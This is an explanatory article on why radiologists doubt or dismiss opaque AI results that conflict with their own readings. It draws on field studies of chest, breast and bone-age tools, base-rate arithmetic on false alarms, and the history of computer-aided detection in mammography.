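# Why radiologists and other experts doubt AI predictions that conflict with their own, and what opacity adds to the doubt

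## How radiologists read scans with an AI tool, and what counts as a conflict

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images (X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasounds, mammograms) and reports the findings to the doctor who ordered them. Radiology uses far more artificial intelligence than most of medicine. Many hospitals run software that searches a scan for a lung nodule or a brain bleed, and the radiologist sees the software's result alongside the images. The two readings often agree. When they conflict, a specialist with years of training has to decide how much weight to give a result that usually comes without an explanation. Much of the case for pairing a person with a machine depends on that decision, because a tool that only confirmed the radiologist's view would never change a diagnosis.

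### From request to signed report

A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The treating doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and orders a CT scan. Staff choose the scanner settings, a technologist takes the images, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next case. A radiologist scrolls through the slices, compares them with older scans, checks the request and the patient's record, dictates a report and signs it, becoming answerable for what it says. Jiao, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe demonstrations of AI at almost every step, from ordering the examination to billing for it. A conflict over the diagnosis can arise at only a few of these steps.

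Triage tools screen incoming scans before anyone looks at them and move the suspicious ones up the queue. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) covers one hospital deployment where this cut the average time to a report on scans showing a pulmonary embolism from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A radiologist who sees why a scan was moved up knows the AI's prediction before looking at the scan.

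Other results appear during the reading, usually as an overlay on the images. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* describes a preference study in which breast radiologists wanted to see the marks only after finishing their own review. The order may well affect what a reader concludes. Sometimes the result isn't available when the radiologist reads the scan. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, treat this problem as common enough to need explaining to users.

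The AI can also give its results after the radiologist has read the scan. One design described in the review compares the dictated report with the software's detections and alerts the radiologist only if the two conflict.

### What the output looks like

The simplest output is a mark, such as a circle or box, around a suspicious spot. A score is the software's rating, as a number or category, of how suspicious the scan or one spot on it is. A heat map colors the image to show which regions most affected the result. Some tools return a measurement, such as a child's bone age estimated from a hand X-ray.

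Most of these tools answer one question about one type of image, as Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains. A department that wants wide coverage has to run dozens of them and gets separate answers with no overall description of the scan.

Newer products fill in part of the report. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that looks for 182 findings on CT scans and passes them to the reporting system as draft content. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a company release from the same month, describes models that turn images into written observations, which radiologists confirm, edit or reject. Radiologists can ignore a circle on an image if they disagree with it, but they have to delete or rewrite a drafted sentence they think is wrong before signing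 the report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology and 331 of the total in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, the kind that writes text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports, for instance, had a designation that speeds up review but does not permit sale (Aidoc, 2026).

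Authorization doesn't mean a tool is used. The best figures on use are British, because every radiology department in the UK answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three quarters of departments had some AI, up from 69% a year earlier. It helped interpret images in 58% of them, prioritized scans in 26% and drafted reports in 11%. American figures are less complete, but about 47% of the 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had started using cancer-detection AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. So an unexplained mark or score is still the typical output, and nearly all the research on conflicts concerns tools that produce one.

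### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 50 of them have the disease, and the tool marks the scans as follows. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Tool marks the scan | Tool leaves it unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No disease | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the tool marks, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it leaves unmarked, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A radiologist looking at a marked scan wants to know how likely the mark is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of marks that turn out to be disease, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three marks are false alarms, even though the tool is right for 90% of people overall.

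Healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces many false marks. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same tool would mark 9 of them and 99 healthy people, and the PPV would drop to about 8%. Most diseases are uncommon, as Knowable Magazine points out, and they are even rarer in screening, where the people scanned have no symptoms.

In screening, *recall* means calling a person back for further tests. If every mark in the table led to a recall, 140 people would come back so that doctors could find 45 cases. (Computer scientists use the same word for sensitivity, which causes some confusion in papers that both groups read.)

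### When nobody has the certain answer

To fill in the table, someone has to know which 50 people are ill. In a study, researchers get this from the *reference standard*, the answer against which they score both the human and the machine. It can be a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue, or the agreed view of several specialists looking at the same images. The agreed view is much weaker, since the specialists may all miss the same faint abnormality.

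Biopsies are invasive, so doctors perform them mainly on patients with suspicious findings and seldom use them to check a clean scan. This makes missed disease hard to count, as Mosaic's study shows. The company ran its models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then judged a random subset of the cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both had flagged something, without knowing which had flagged it. Hiding the source made the comparison of flagged findings fair, but the panels didn't review disease that both had missed, so the study cannot give the total number of misses for either.

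Bone age is harder still, because no tissue sample contains a child's "true" bone age. It is a comparison with typical children, and experts differ over it. The suspected embolism discussed earlier raises a similar problem. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in a minor branch and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends full-dose blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to watch and wait. The evidence on such clots is mixed and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor, so even a perfect reading of the scan would not show who was right.

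Developers also tend to exclude uncertain cases before a tool reaches a hospital. According to Works in Progress, they usually train on scans with an unambiguous diagnosis, confirmed by two or three experts or a pathology result, and leave out blurry or badly angled images. As a result, the tool performs better on easy cases. Conflicts presumably occur mostly in hard cases, where the radiologist is also least sure, so a published accuracy figure may overstate how well the tool does in the cases where someone needs to rely on it.

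### The four outcomes of a conflict

A conflict occurs when the AI output and the expert's judgment lead to different conclusions. If the question is yes or no and a reference standard exists, either the AI or the expert must be right. The expert either keeps the first judgment or changes it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Expert holds | Expert changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert was right | Correct result; the AI's error does no harm | New error, which the expert would not have made alone |
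| AI was right | The expert's error stands | Correct result; the AI has rescued the case |

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic, told Knowable Magazine that the problem is making sure radiologists do this every time. She suggests monitoring how often each radiologist accepts the tool's results. Someone who accepts 99 in 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate probably trusts it too much. This check catches gross over-trust, but an acceptance rate that matches the tool's accuracy is little evidence of appropriate reliance. A radiologist who accepts 95 results and overrules five could be accepting all five wrong ones and rejecting five correct ones.

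Always deferring to an AI tool that is more accurate overall can mean losing correct findings by the radiologist. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Out of 100 real nodules, the tool misses 5 and the radiologist misses 10. If the radiologist also misses all 5 that the tool misses, they conflict over 5 nodules and the tool is right each time. If they never miss the same nodule, they conflict over 15, and the radiologist is right about 5 of those. Langlotz expects radiologists to catch some of what the tool misses because the two approach the task so differently.

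The grid fits slightly less well when a question isn't yes-or-no. Two conflicting estimates of bone age can both be wrong, and Pozzi and colleagues stress that a doctor and an AI tool may each be partly right about a treatment.

### Marks the expert passed over, and findings the AI left unmarked

When the AI marks something the expert passed as normal, the expert at least knows where to look again. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the worry to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". Rechecking takes longer when there are more marks. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz said that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each detection is true or false. Older computer-aided detection software for mammograms had a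 bad reputation for this.

When the radiologist marks something that the AI leaves unmarked, there is no AI mark to inspect, and it isn't always clear that the two conflict. A nodule detector isn't built to check ribs, so the lack of a mark on a broken rib doesn't contradict the radiologist's finding. A result that hasn't arrived yet can also look much like one with no findings. Before interpreting a missing mark, the radiologist has to know what the tool covers and that it ran.

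Hospitals can also decide which of these conflicts someone has to resolve. Many breast-screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the 2026 review describes two ways of adding AI. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, the AI served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, and any conflict, in either direction, went to a second human. This removed up to 87% of second readings by humans. In a program running in ordinary practice, the AI was used only after both radiologists had read the scan. If they had agreed not to recall the woman but the AI flagged the scan, an arbitrator decided. If the scan concerned the radiologists but the AI didn't flag it, it was handled as it would have been without AI. This program found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

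### Opacity

*Opacity* is the user's inability to see why a tool produced a given result. Studies of organizations used the term before *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) applied it to radiology in a field study at a large American hospital. The paper cites Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished several sources of opacity. A company may keep its model and training data secret. A user may lack the technical training to understand them even if the company published everything. And a modern image model computes its output through so many layers of weighted sums that its developers often cannot explain why a particular scan got a particular score.

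These sources call for different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy and teaching addresses a lack of training, but neither does much about complexity. Lebovitz and colleagues also point to a lack of time. A radiologist with a full worklist could not work through the logic behind each result even if all of it were visible.

Not knowing why a tool produced a particular result is a different problem from not knowing how well the tool works, though the two are easy to confuse. A radiologist may know from the table above that about one mark in three is real, but not know whether the mark on this patient's left lung is one of them. Another may have a heat map showing what drove the result, but no evidence that the tool works on their hospital's scanners. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, and that 38% of the 2024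 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites were tested at only one.

Knowing a tool better can partly make up for not knowing the reasons for its predictions. Kottler gives the example of a radiologist who knows that a certain tool errs on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. The radiologist can see the blur in such a scan and take that error rate into account, even without knowing why the software marked a particular spot. Few doctors get this kind of training. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey that Knowable Magazine cites, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training in AI, and only 11% had received a lot.

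## What radiologists in three hospital departments did when the AI disagreed

Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months of 2019 watching how radiologists at an American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside, dealt with unexplained AI results. They followed 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and pediatric departments for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Because Urbanside trains young doctors, its radiologists often reason aloud as they work, so the researchers could hear them form an opinion before the AI result appeared. The researchers also watched cases without AI, some of them during technical failures, to learn how each department reached a diagnosis unaided.

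The chest department used its tool to look for lung nodules, the breast department to look for cancer on mammograms, and the pediatric department to estimate bone age. All three tools relied on neural networks, had published accuracy close to that of radiologists, and gave results without explanations. In every department, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. The software stayed the same throughout, because approved systems in the United States could not keep learning while in use.

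*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier and shorter paper on the same hospital, covered 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnoses, about a third of them made with AI. It includes some figures that the later paper leaves out, and the two papers differ on one important point about the chest department.

### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small round spot of tissue, usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. On a CT slice, both a nodule and a blood vessel in cross-section look like small white circles, and one scan can show hundreds of them. Radiologists tell them apart by scrolling through the neighboring slices to see whether the circle continues, as a vessel does, or stops abruptly, as a nodule does. Some parts of the lung lie behind ribs, and the image blurs if the patient doesn't breathe in deeply enough. Dr. E asked aloud whether she was hallucinating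 a nodule as she peered at a spot behind two ribs.

Once chest radiologists had spotted a nodule, judging it was easier because they had fairly explicit criteria, such as whether it was larger than five millimeters and whether it had grown since the last scan. Their main fear was missing a nodule.

The AI tool drew circles on the CT images. When neither it nor the radiologist found anything, the radiologist felt relieved and moved on. But in most of the cases the researchers watched, the two readings conflicted. Sometimes the tool didn't mark a nodule that the radiologist had found. More often it circled spots that the radiologist had passed over, and the radiologist couldn't tell why it had circled those and not others that looked much the same.

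The study's central finding is that the chest radiologists then used what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*, the steps by which experts relate an AI result to their own findings. A radiologist would zoom in on the circled spot and scroll back and forth through the slices around it to see whether it was part of a vessel. They would change the contrast settings to bring out its size, shape and density. If the patient had older scans, they would check whether the spot was new or had changed.

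The radiologist examines the patient's lung again with the same methods as before, but now has a particular place to look and a reason to doubt the first reading. None of these steps reveals why the tool circled the spot, so the radiologist can only guess. Dr. F, for example, checked two unexpected circles and decided that they marked bits of bone protruding into the chest, which can look like nodules. This explanation was plausible and made him more confident in the diagnosis he reported, but he couldn't confirm that the bone had triggered the marks.

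Interrogation could end with the radiologist overruling the AI, as Dr. F did, agreeing with it after reflection, or combining the two readings. Dr. T combined them. He had finished his own analysis when the tool showed three nodules that he hadn't marked. He examined each of them, rejected one and added the other two to his findings, so his final diagnosis differed from both his original reading and the tool's.

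All this took extra time, but the chest radiologists thought it was worth it. When the AI results failed to load for one of her scans, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. When she learned that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI results. She said the tool occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at but not seen. Dr. W, a senior radiologist who had come from a hospital without such a tool, called it "mission-critical".

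### Breast cancer

Each breast radiologist at Urbanside read more than 100 patients' images on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Early cancers show up as tiny white patches in tissue that ranges from white to dark gray. Dr. C compared the search to looking for "a snowball in a snowstorm".

The radiologists agonized even more over what to do about an abnormality than over finding it. Cancerous breast tissue can look much like healthy tissue, and colleagues often disagreed about the same spot. Dr. C once found a small, sharp-edged gray oval that hadn't changed for several years, in a woman whose history suggested no special risk. All of this suggested the spot was harmless, but Dr. C couldn't bring herself to ignore it and recalled the woman for more tests.

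The breast tool marked suspicious areas with a star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. Its results differed from the radiologist's in the large majority of observed cases, mostly because it marked areas the radiologist had not. Dr. K looked at one marked patch and saw tissue just like the normal tissue elsewhere on the image.

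The breast radiologists opened the AI results, glanced at the marked areas and usually moved on. "I blow so many things off," Dr. G said, giving scars and stable calcifications as examples. The department expected little from the tool after years of such false alarms, although Dr. B admitted that it detected small calcifications better than she did.

The radiologists gave no more weight to a missing mark. Dr. I said that if a spot worried the radiologist, the AI's failure to mark it would be no reason to skip the biopsy. In another case, this policy may have led to an unnecessary callback. Dr. L was reading new images of a woman whom a colleague had called back the week before. She opened the original mammogram and was somewhat surprised that the tool hadn't marked the lesion her colleague had noticed. She then read the new images and judged the area benign. Lebovitz had earlier used what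 appears to be Dr. L's remark about the unmarked lesion as an example of radiologists treating a missing mark as the tool's mistake. The later paper adds the benign result, which suggests that the tool may have been right not to mark the lesion.

Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists often judged the spots benign after such additional imaging, and that paying attention to the AI might have spared some patients the tests. This is weak evidence in the tool's favor. Most women whom radiologists recall don't have cancer, so even a tool that left spots unmarked at random would look right most of the time. The researchers also had no long-term health records, so they couldn't tell whether Dr. L's judgment was correct.

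### Bone age

Doctors order a bone-age test when a child is growing slowly or reaching puberty late, partly to help decide on growth hormone treatment. The radiologist compares one X-ray of the hand with an atlas that has a standard image for each year of age, picks the closest match and reports whether the child's bone age is in the normal range. On some days, Urbanside's pediatric radiologists did seven or eight of these among 40 to 50 other examinations. They thought the test was easy, and one told Lebovitz that anyone with a high school education could read a bone age.

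They were also enthusiastic about the AI tool, which the department introduced in 2018. The tool entered its bone age estimate directly into the draft report, in years and months, and labeled it normal or abnormal. In about a third of the cases, the estimate roughly matched the radiologist's. In the rest, the radiologists became unsure about a task that had seemed simple, and Dr. D began to wonder whether she knew how to read bone ages at all.

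In one case she studied the gaps between a boy's finger bones and estimated his bone age at between 8 and 9. The AI put it between 9 and 10, and closer to 10. To find out why, she went back to the same X-ray and atlas, but she found nothing new. She decided the AI was overestimating and stayed with "8 or 9". The 2019 paper evidently describes the same scene, and in that version she adds that she sometimes changes her mind after seeing the AI's estimate.

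Dr. D had little else to check. She gave more weight to the bones nearer the fingertips and suspected that the tool might be using the wrist, but neither she nor Dr. A knew whether it was. Heat maps were available for the underlying algorithm, but Urbanside hadn't installed them. Ages given to the month were also hard to check, because the atlas goes up in steps of a year and the radiologists couldn't picture a hand aged 11 years and 8 months.

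According to Lebovitz, the pediatric radiologists changed the AI's estimate in over 68% of cases, by one month to two and a half years. These changes were deliberate, since leaving the estimate in the draft would have taken no effort. Published tests, however, had found that the tool agreed with pediatric radiologists more than 95% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because the 95% refers to the verdict of normal or abnormal and the 68% to the age itself. The normal range is wide; one radiologist mentioned a standard deviation of 28 months. That radiologist changed an AI estimate for an 18-year-old from 17 years 4 months to 19 years, and the result was normal either way. Many of the corrections may therefore have made no difference to a child's treatment, but Lebovitz doesn't report how many changed the verdict.

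The tool also influenced radiologists who rejected most of its estimates. One began giving bone ages in years and months, and told Lebovitz she had probably been doing so since the department started using the AI.

### Engaged and unengaged use

Lebovitz and colleagues say the chest radiologists practiced *engaged augmentation*, in which experts relate the AI's result to their own judgment and are willing to change that judgment. They say radiologists in the other two departments practiced *unengaged "augmentation"*, in which experts open the result, then either ignore it or accept it without much thought. "Augmentation" is in quotation marks here because the tool adds so little.

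According to the paper, unengaged use is much closer to automation than to collaboration. That is a fair description of accepting results without thought, but it hardly fits the breast radiologists, who mostly ignored the tool and so made the decision themselves.

Opacity can't by itself explain why only the chest radiologists investigated when the AI disagreed with them. The three tools were about equally opaque, and radiologists in all three departments complained about it, yet the chest radiologists regularly used the results. Opacity may explain why a conflict was so unsettling. General hostility to technology doesn't explain the difference between the departments, since all three welcomed new tools. One of Urbanside's AI research leaders thought that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well, but all three tools had good published results, so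 that doesn't explain the difference either.

The size of the contrast is less certain. In the 2019 paper, Lebovitz groups the chest and breast radiologists together. Both paused briefly over the AI's marks, decided that most were false alarms and rarely changed a diagnosis. In the 2022 paper, the chest radiologists regularly update their opinions. The later paper draws on about twice as many cases and treats the two departments separately, which may explain the change, but neither paper reports how many lung diagnoses changed because of the AI. The accounts of Dr. V and Dr. W are good evidence that chest radiologists valued the tool, but there is less evidence of how often it changed what they reported.

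The line between interrogating a mark and dismissing it also depends on the observer. Dr. F's quick check of his two circles counts as interrogation. Dr. Z's response to marks on a mammogram counts as dismissal because she rejected them after recognizing the mass from images taken a couple of years earlier. Yet both had a reason that came from the patient's images. The breast radiologists may have been doing the same thing faster, having already done their checking before they opened the AI results.

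### Three possible reasons for the difference

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that future research examine three factors that might lead experts to interrogate an AI result: whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time pressure they are under, and how rich their other evidence is.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the AI | High, mostly about missing a nodule | High, mostly about whether a finding is malignant | Low |
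| Time pressure | Heavy workload | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Heavy workload, but only seven or eight bone ages a day |
| Evidence for a second look | Hundreds of adjustable CT images, older scans | Eight mammogram views, older mammograms, patient records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and an atlas |
| Usual response to a conflict | Investigate, sometimes change the diagnosis | Glance and dismiss | Look again at the same X-ray, keep own estimate |

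Uncertainty could explain what the radiologists did in all three departments. Chest radiologists were afraid of missing nodules, and the tool pointed to possible ones. Breast radiologists found it hardest to judge whether a spot was malignant, and a star marking the spot didn't help much with that. Radiologists had little doubt about their bone-age readings, so a conflicting estimate from the tool could only add to it.

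The problem with this explanation is that the researchers learned how useful each tool was largely from the people whose behavior they wanted to explain. A radiologist who seldom investigates the AI's marks is unlikely to discover a useful one, and so has little reason to start, though a single case can change that. Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, followed staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023. One breast radiologist, whom they call Eta, examined a woman and found a large cancer in an area that the AI had flagged and two colleagues had passed over. The colleagues had recalled the woman only because of something else in the same breast. Eta now rechecks the AI's flags and spends much more time on each image. The near miss didn't make the tool any easier to understand, so Eta's new opinion of its value seems to explain the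 change.

Time pressure plausibly explains the breast department's behavior, but it explains the other two departments' behavior poorly. Chest radiologists were also busy but still made time. Pediatric radiologists had few bone ages to read, and Dr. D did take a second look. Radiologists under the same pressure can also respond differently. In Eta's department, a radiologist with over 30 years of screening experience often ignored the AI on the grounds that it only slowed the work down.

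The amount of evidence available best explains Dr. D's difficulty. She had one picture of a hand, while a chest radiologist who doubts a circle can view the spot in many ways. But the breast radiologists had plenty to look at and still didn't investigate, so having more evidence isn't enough on its own.

A hospital in Brisbane is a closer comparison because its tool also read chest CT scans. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), by Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, reports on 43 interviews with staff before, during and after the tool's introduction. In the last round, one consultant used the tool as a final check on complicated scans. Another used it to locate possible findings and then assessed them on the ordinary images, much as the Urbanside chest radiologists did. A third called the output clutter and usually ignored it. These are the consultants'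 own accounts rather than observations, but they suggest that having CT images to check doesn't by itself explain how Urbanside's chest department behaved.

Other studies suggest that users can question an AI's reading of a single X-ray. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) reports on fieldwork in France in 2019 and 2020, which included watching three trainee radiologists use a chest X-ray tool. When the tool labeled one image as tuberculosis, a trainee ruled that out from the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes about pneumonia, not from the image. In Denmark, Galsgaard and Buch met a radiographer, a specialist in taking images who doesn't normally diagnose them, who had begun comparing a knee X-ray tool's written findings with the image. If the two clearly conflicted, the radiographer asked a senior colleague. That tool supplied text as well as arrows,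 so its user had more to check than users of the bone-age tool did.

The form of the result may therefore matter as well as the amount of other evidence. A circle on a lung shows the radiologist where to look, but an estimate of almost 10 years gives Dr. D no particular bone to examine. This would help explain what happened in pediatrics, though not in the breast department, where the tool also marked exact places.

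Three departments are too few to separate these explanations, because they differed in all three proposed factors at once, and in other ways too. For instance, the chest and breast tools had been in use for years, while the bone-age tool was new, and Lebovitz and colleagues think the pediatric radiologists might have developed ways of interrogating it given more time. To find out which factor matters, researchers would have to change one while keeping the tool and task the same, for example by giving breast radiologists ten minutes per patient instead of three.

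### Whether the radiologists were right

The Urbanside study doesn't show which department handled its conflicts best, because the researchers didn't learn what became of the patients. The two nodules that Dr. T added might have been early cancers, or harmless spots that led to needless scans. The breast radiologists might have dismissed mostly false alarms. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that experts who engage with a tool could take on its errors over time. They also caution that Urbanside was a well-funded hospital with leading specialists, and hospitals with fewer resources may see more unengaged use. The radiologists used 2019 tools, so the rates of conflict are weak evidence about current products.

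Later accounts from breast screening include more cases of radiologists deferring to the AI than the Urbanside study does. Some of the French radiologists whom Anichini and colleagues interviewed readily corrected the AI when it flagged surgical scars as cancer. But they also said they sometimes dropped a minor concern when the AI flagged nothing. One said she would skip an extra image of a minor asymmetry if the AI hadn't flagged it. Dr. I at Urbanside had rejected that kind of reasoning, at least when deciding whether to biopsy.

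One of the Danish screeners, by contrast, had become more likely to recall a woman when the AI gave a middling risk score, even without seeing anything on the mammogram to justify it. The same radiologist found it easy to overrule a low score. This led to more recalls and more time spent on each screening. Galsgaard and Buch don't report whether the additional recalls led to any cancer diagnoses.

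## How frequent false alarms teach experts to dismiss a tool

The Urbanside breast radiologists who dismissed most of the AI's marks may have been reasoning well. Disease is so rare in screening that most marks are false alarms, and marks on scans that a radiologist has already cleared are wrong even more often.

### The chance that a conflicting flag is cancer

If a clinic screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have breast cancer, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool flags on average 5.4 of the 6 women with cancer and 99.4 of the 994 healthy women. About 5 of the 105 women flagged, or 5%, have cancer.

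Most of those cancers cause no conflict, because the radiologist sees them too. Suppose the radiologist finds 85% of cancers and clears 92% of healthy women, and the tool is as accurate on scans the radiologist misreads as on any others. The radiologist misses 0.9 cancers, and the tool flags 0.81 of them. The radiologist also clears 914 healthy women, and the tool flags 91 of those. So of about 92 flags that conflict with the radiologist's all-clear, fewer than one is cancer, which gives each flag a 0.9% chance of being right.

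The same result follows from the odds. The tool flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 9. The radiologist clears 15% of cancers and 92% of healthy women, so an all-clear divides the odds by about 6. The two effects nearly cancel, so the woman is only slightly more likely to have cancer than before anyone read her scan. If the radiologist had also found the scan suspicious, her chance of cancer would be 37%.

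Real screening programs have produced similar figures. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Staff saw the AI's result only if it flagged a scan that routine double reading had not recalled. This happened 1,345 times, and 11 of those women (0.8%) turned out to have cancer.

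*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study in which an AI read 15,356 mammograms alongside two radiologists. The paper's totals imply that 861 of the AI's 1,223 flags were on scans neither radiologist had thought suspicious. Only 10 of those 861 scans (1.2%) turned out to show cancer, compared with 92 (25%) of the 362 that at least one radiologist had also thought suspicious. In both studies, the cancer rates for flags that conflicted with the radiologists are minimums, because the women had not been followed for long enough to count cancers that everyone dismissed.

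A disagreement between the AI and a radiologist can mean something very different in a laboratory test than in a screening clinic, because researchers often include a much higher share of cancers in the test. In a Singapore reader study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI flagged 236 readings that consultants had called negative, and 157 of them were cancers. Consultants who dismissed those flags would usually have been wrong, though the same habit would be fairly accurate in a screening clinic.

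### How shared errors and better tools change the figure

The table assumes 60 cancers among 10,000 women and varies one other assumption at a time. It counts only the AI's flags on scans that the radiologist has cleared.

| Assumption | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Chance that a flag is cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.1 | 914 | 0.9% |
| Tool finds every cancer | 9 | 914 | 1.0% |
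| Tool finds only 30% of the cancers the radiologist missed | 2.7 | 914 | 0.3% |
| Tool's specificity is 97% | 8.1 | 274 | 2.9% |
| Tool's specificity is 99% | 8.1 | 91 | 8.1% |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the first. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested software on Norwegian records, using a threshold that flagged the most suspicious 3% of scans. The software flagged 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 19.0% of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings after an apparently normal scan. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the scan. Still, the gap suggests that cancers radiologists overlook tend to be hard for software too.

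Radiologists and AI also share some false alarms, which helps the tool only a little. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, describes 3,183 three-dimensional mammograms on which radiologists and an AI each had a false-positive rate of 10%. Both were wrong on 71 scans, when chance alone would give about 32. As a result, roughly a seventh fewer of the AI's false flags conflicted with the radiologists' readings than chance would produce.

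Improving a tool's specificity would raise the chance that a conflicting flag is right far more than improving its sensitivity would. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make that chance nine times as high, whereas catching every cancer would barely raise it.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

Breast radiologists had dealt with false alarms for years before the current tools arrived. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for screening mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, one of its algorithms looked for groups of at least three bright spots, which could be calcifications, and another looked for masses with lines radiating from them. The developers had trained the software on only a few hundred cases.

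*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that the FDA required radiologists to read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks, and not to drop their own findings just because the software hadn't marked them.

At first, fewer than 5% of practices adopted CAD. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, then began paying more for mammograms read with it, and *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the boom that followed to this change. CAD use with digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

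*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which the software averaged 2.8 marks per woman and marked 73 of 89 women without cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarizes an early study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Yet CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Radiologists can therefore reject nearly every mark and still benefit from the tool, provided they look at the marks before rejecting them.

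Larger studies were less encouraging. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined the records of 222,135 women at 43 American sites, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. After the change, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%, as NEJM Clinician reports. Biopsies increased by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. A group led by Gromet then reached the opposite conclusion, finding that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small rise in recalls, as AuntMinnie reported in 2008 in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

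The largest study of CAD, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist et al., 2015), compared more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

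These results suggest that false alarms don't always lead radiologists to dismiss a tool. At Fenton's sites, radiologists seem to have followed too many false marks. In Lehman's data, from 2003 to 2009, CAD no longer lowered specificity, as one would expect if radiologists had learned to ignore it. But the two studies covered different sites and years, and these accuracy figures don't show what radiologists did with individual marks.

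*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the disappointing results to false prompts. Commercial CAD systems averaged one to two false prompts per case, so a radiologist who read 100 mammograms a day would have had to reject 100 to 200 of them daily, while a cancer appeared every day or two.

### False alarms from newer tools

Current tools produce far fewer false marks than older CAD did. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted 0.12 false marks per healthy woman with Google's system, while an earlier British study of CAD found 1.59 per case.

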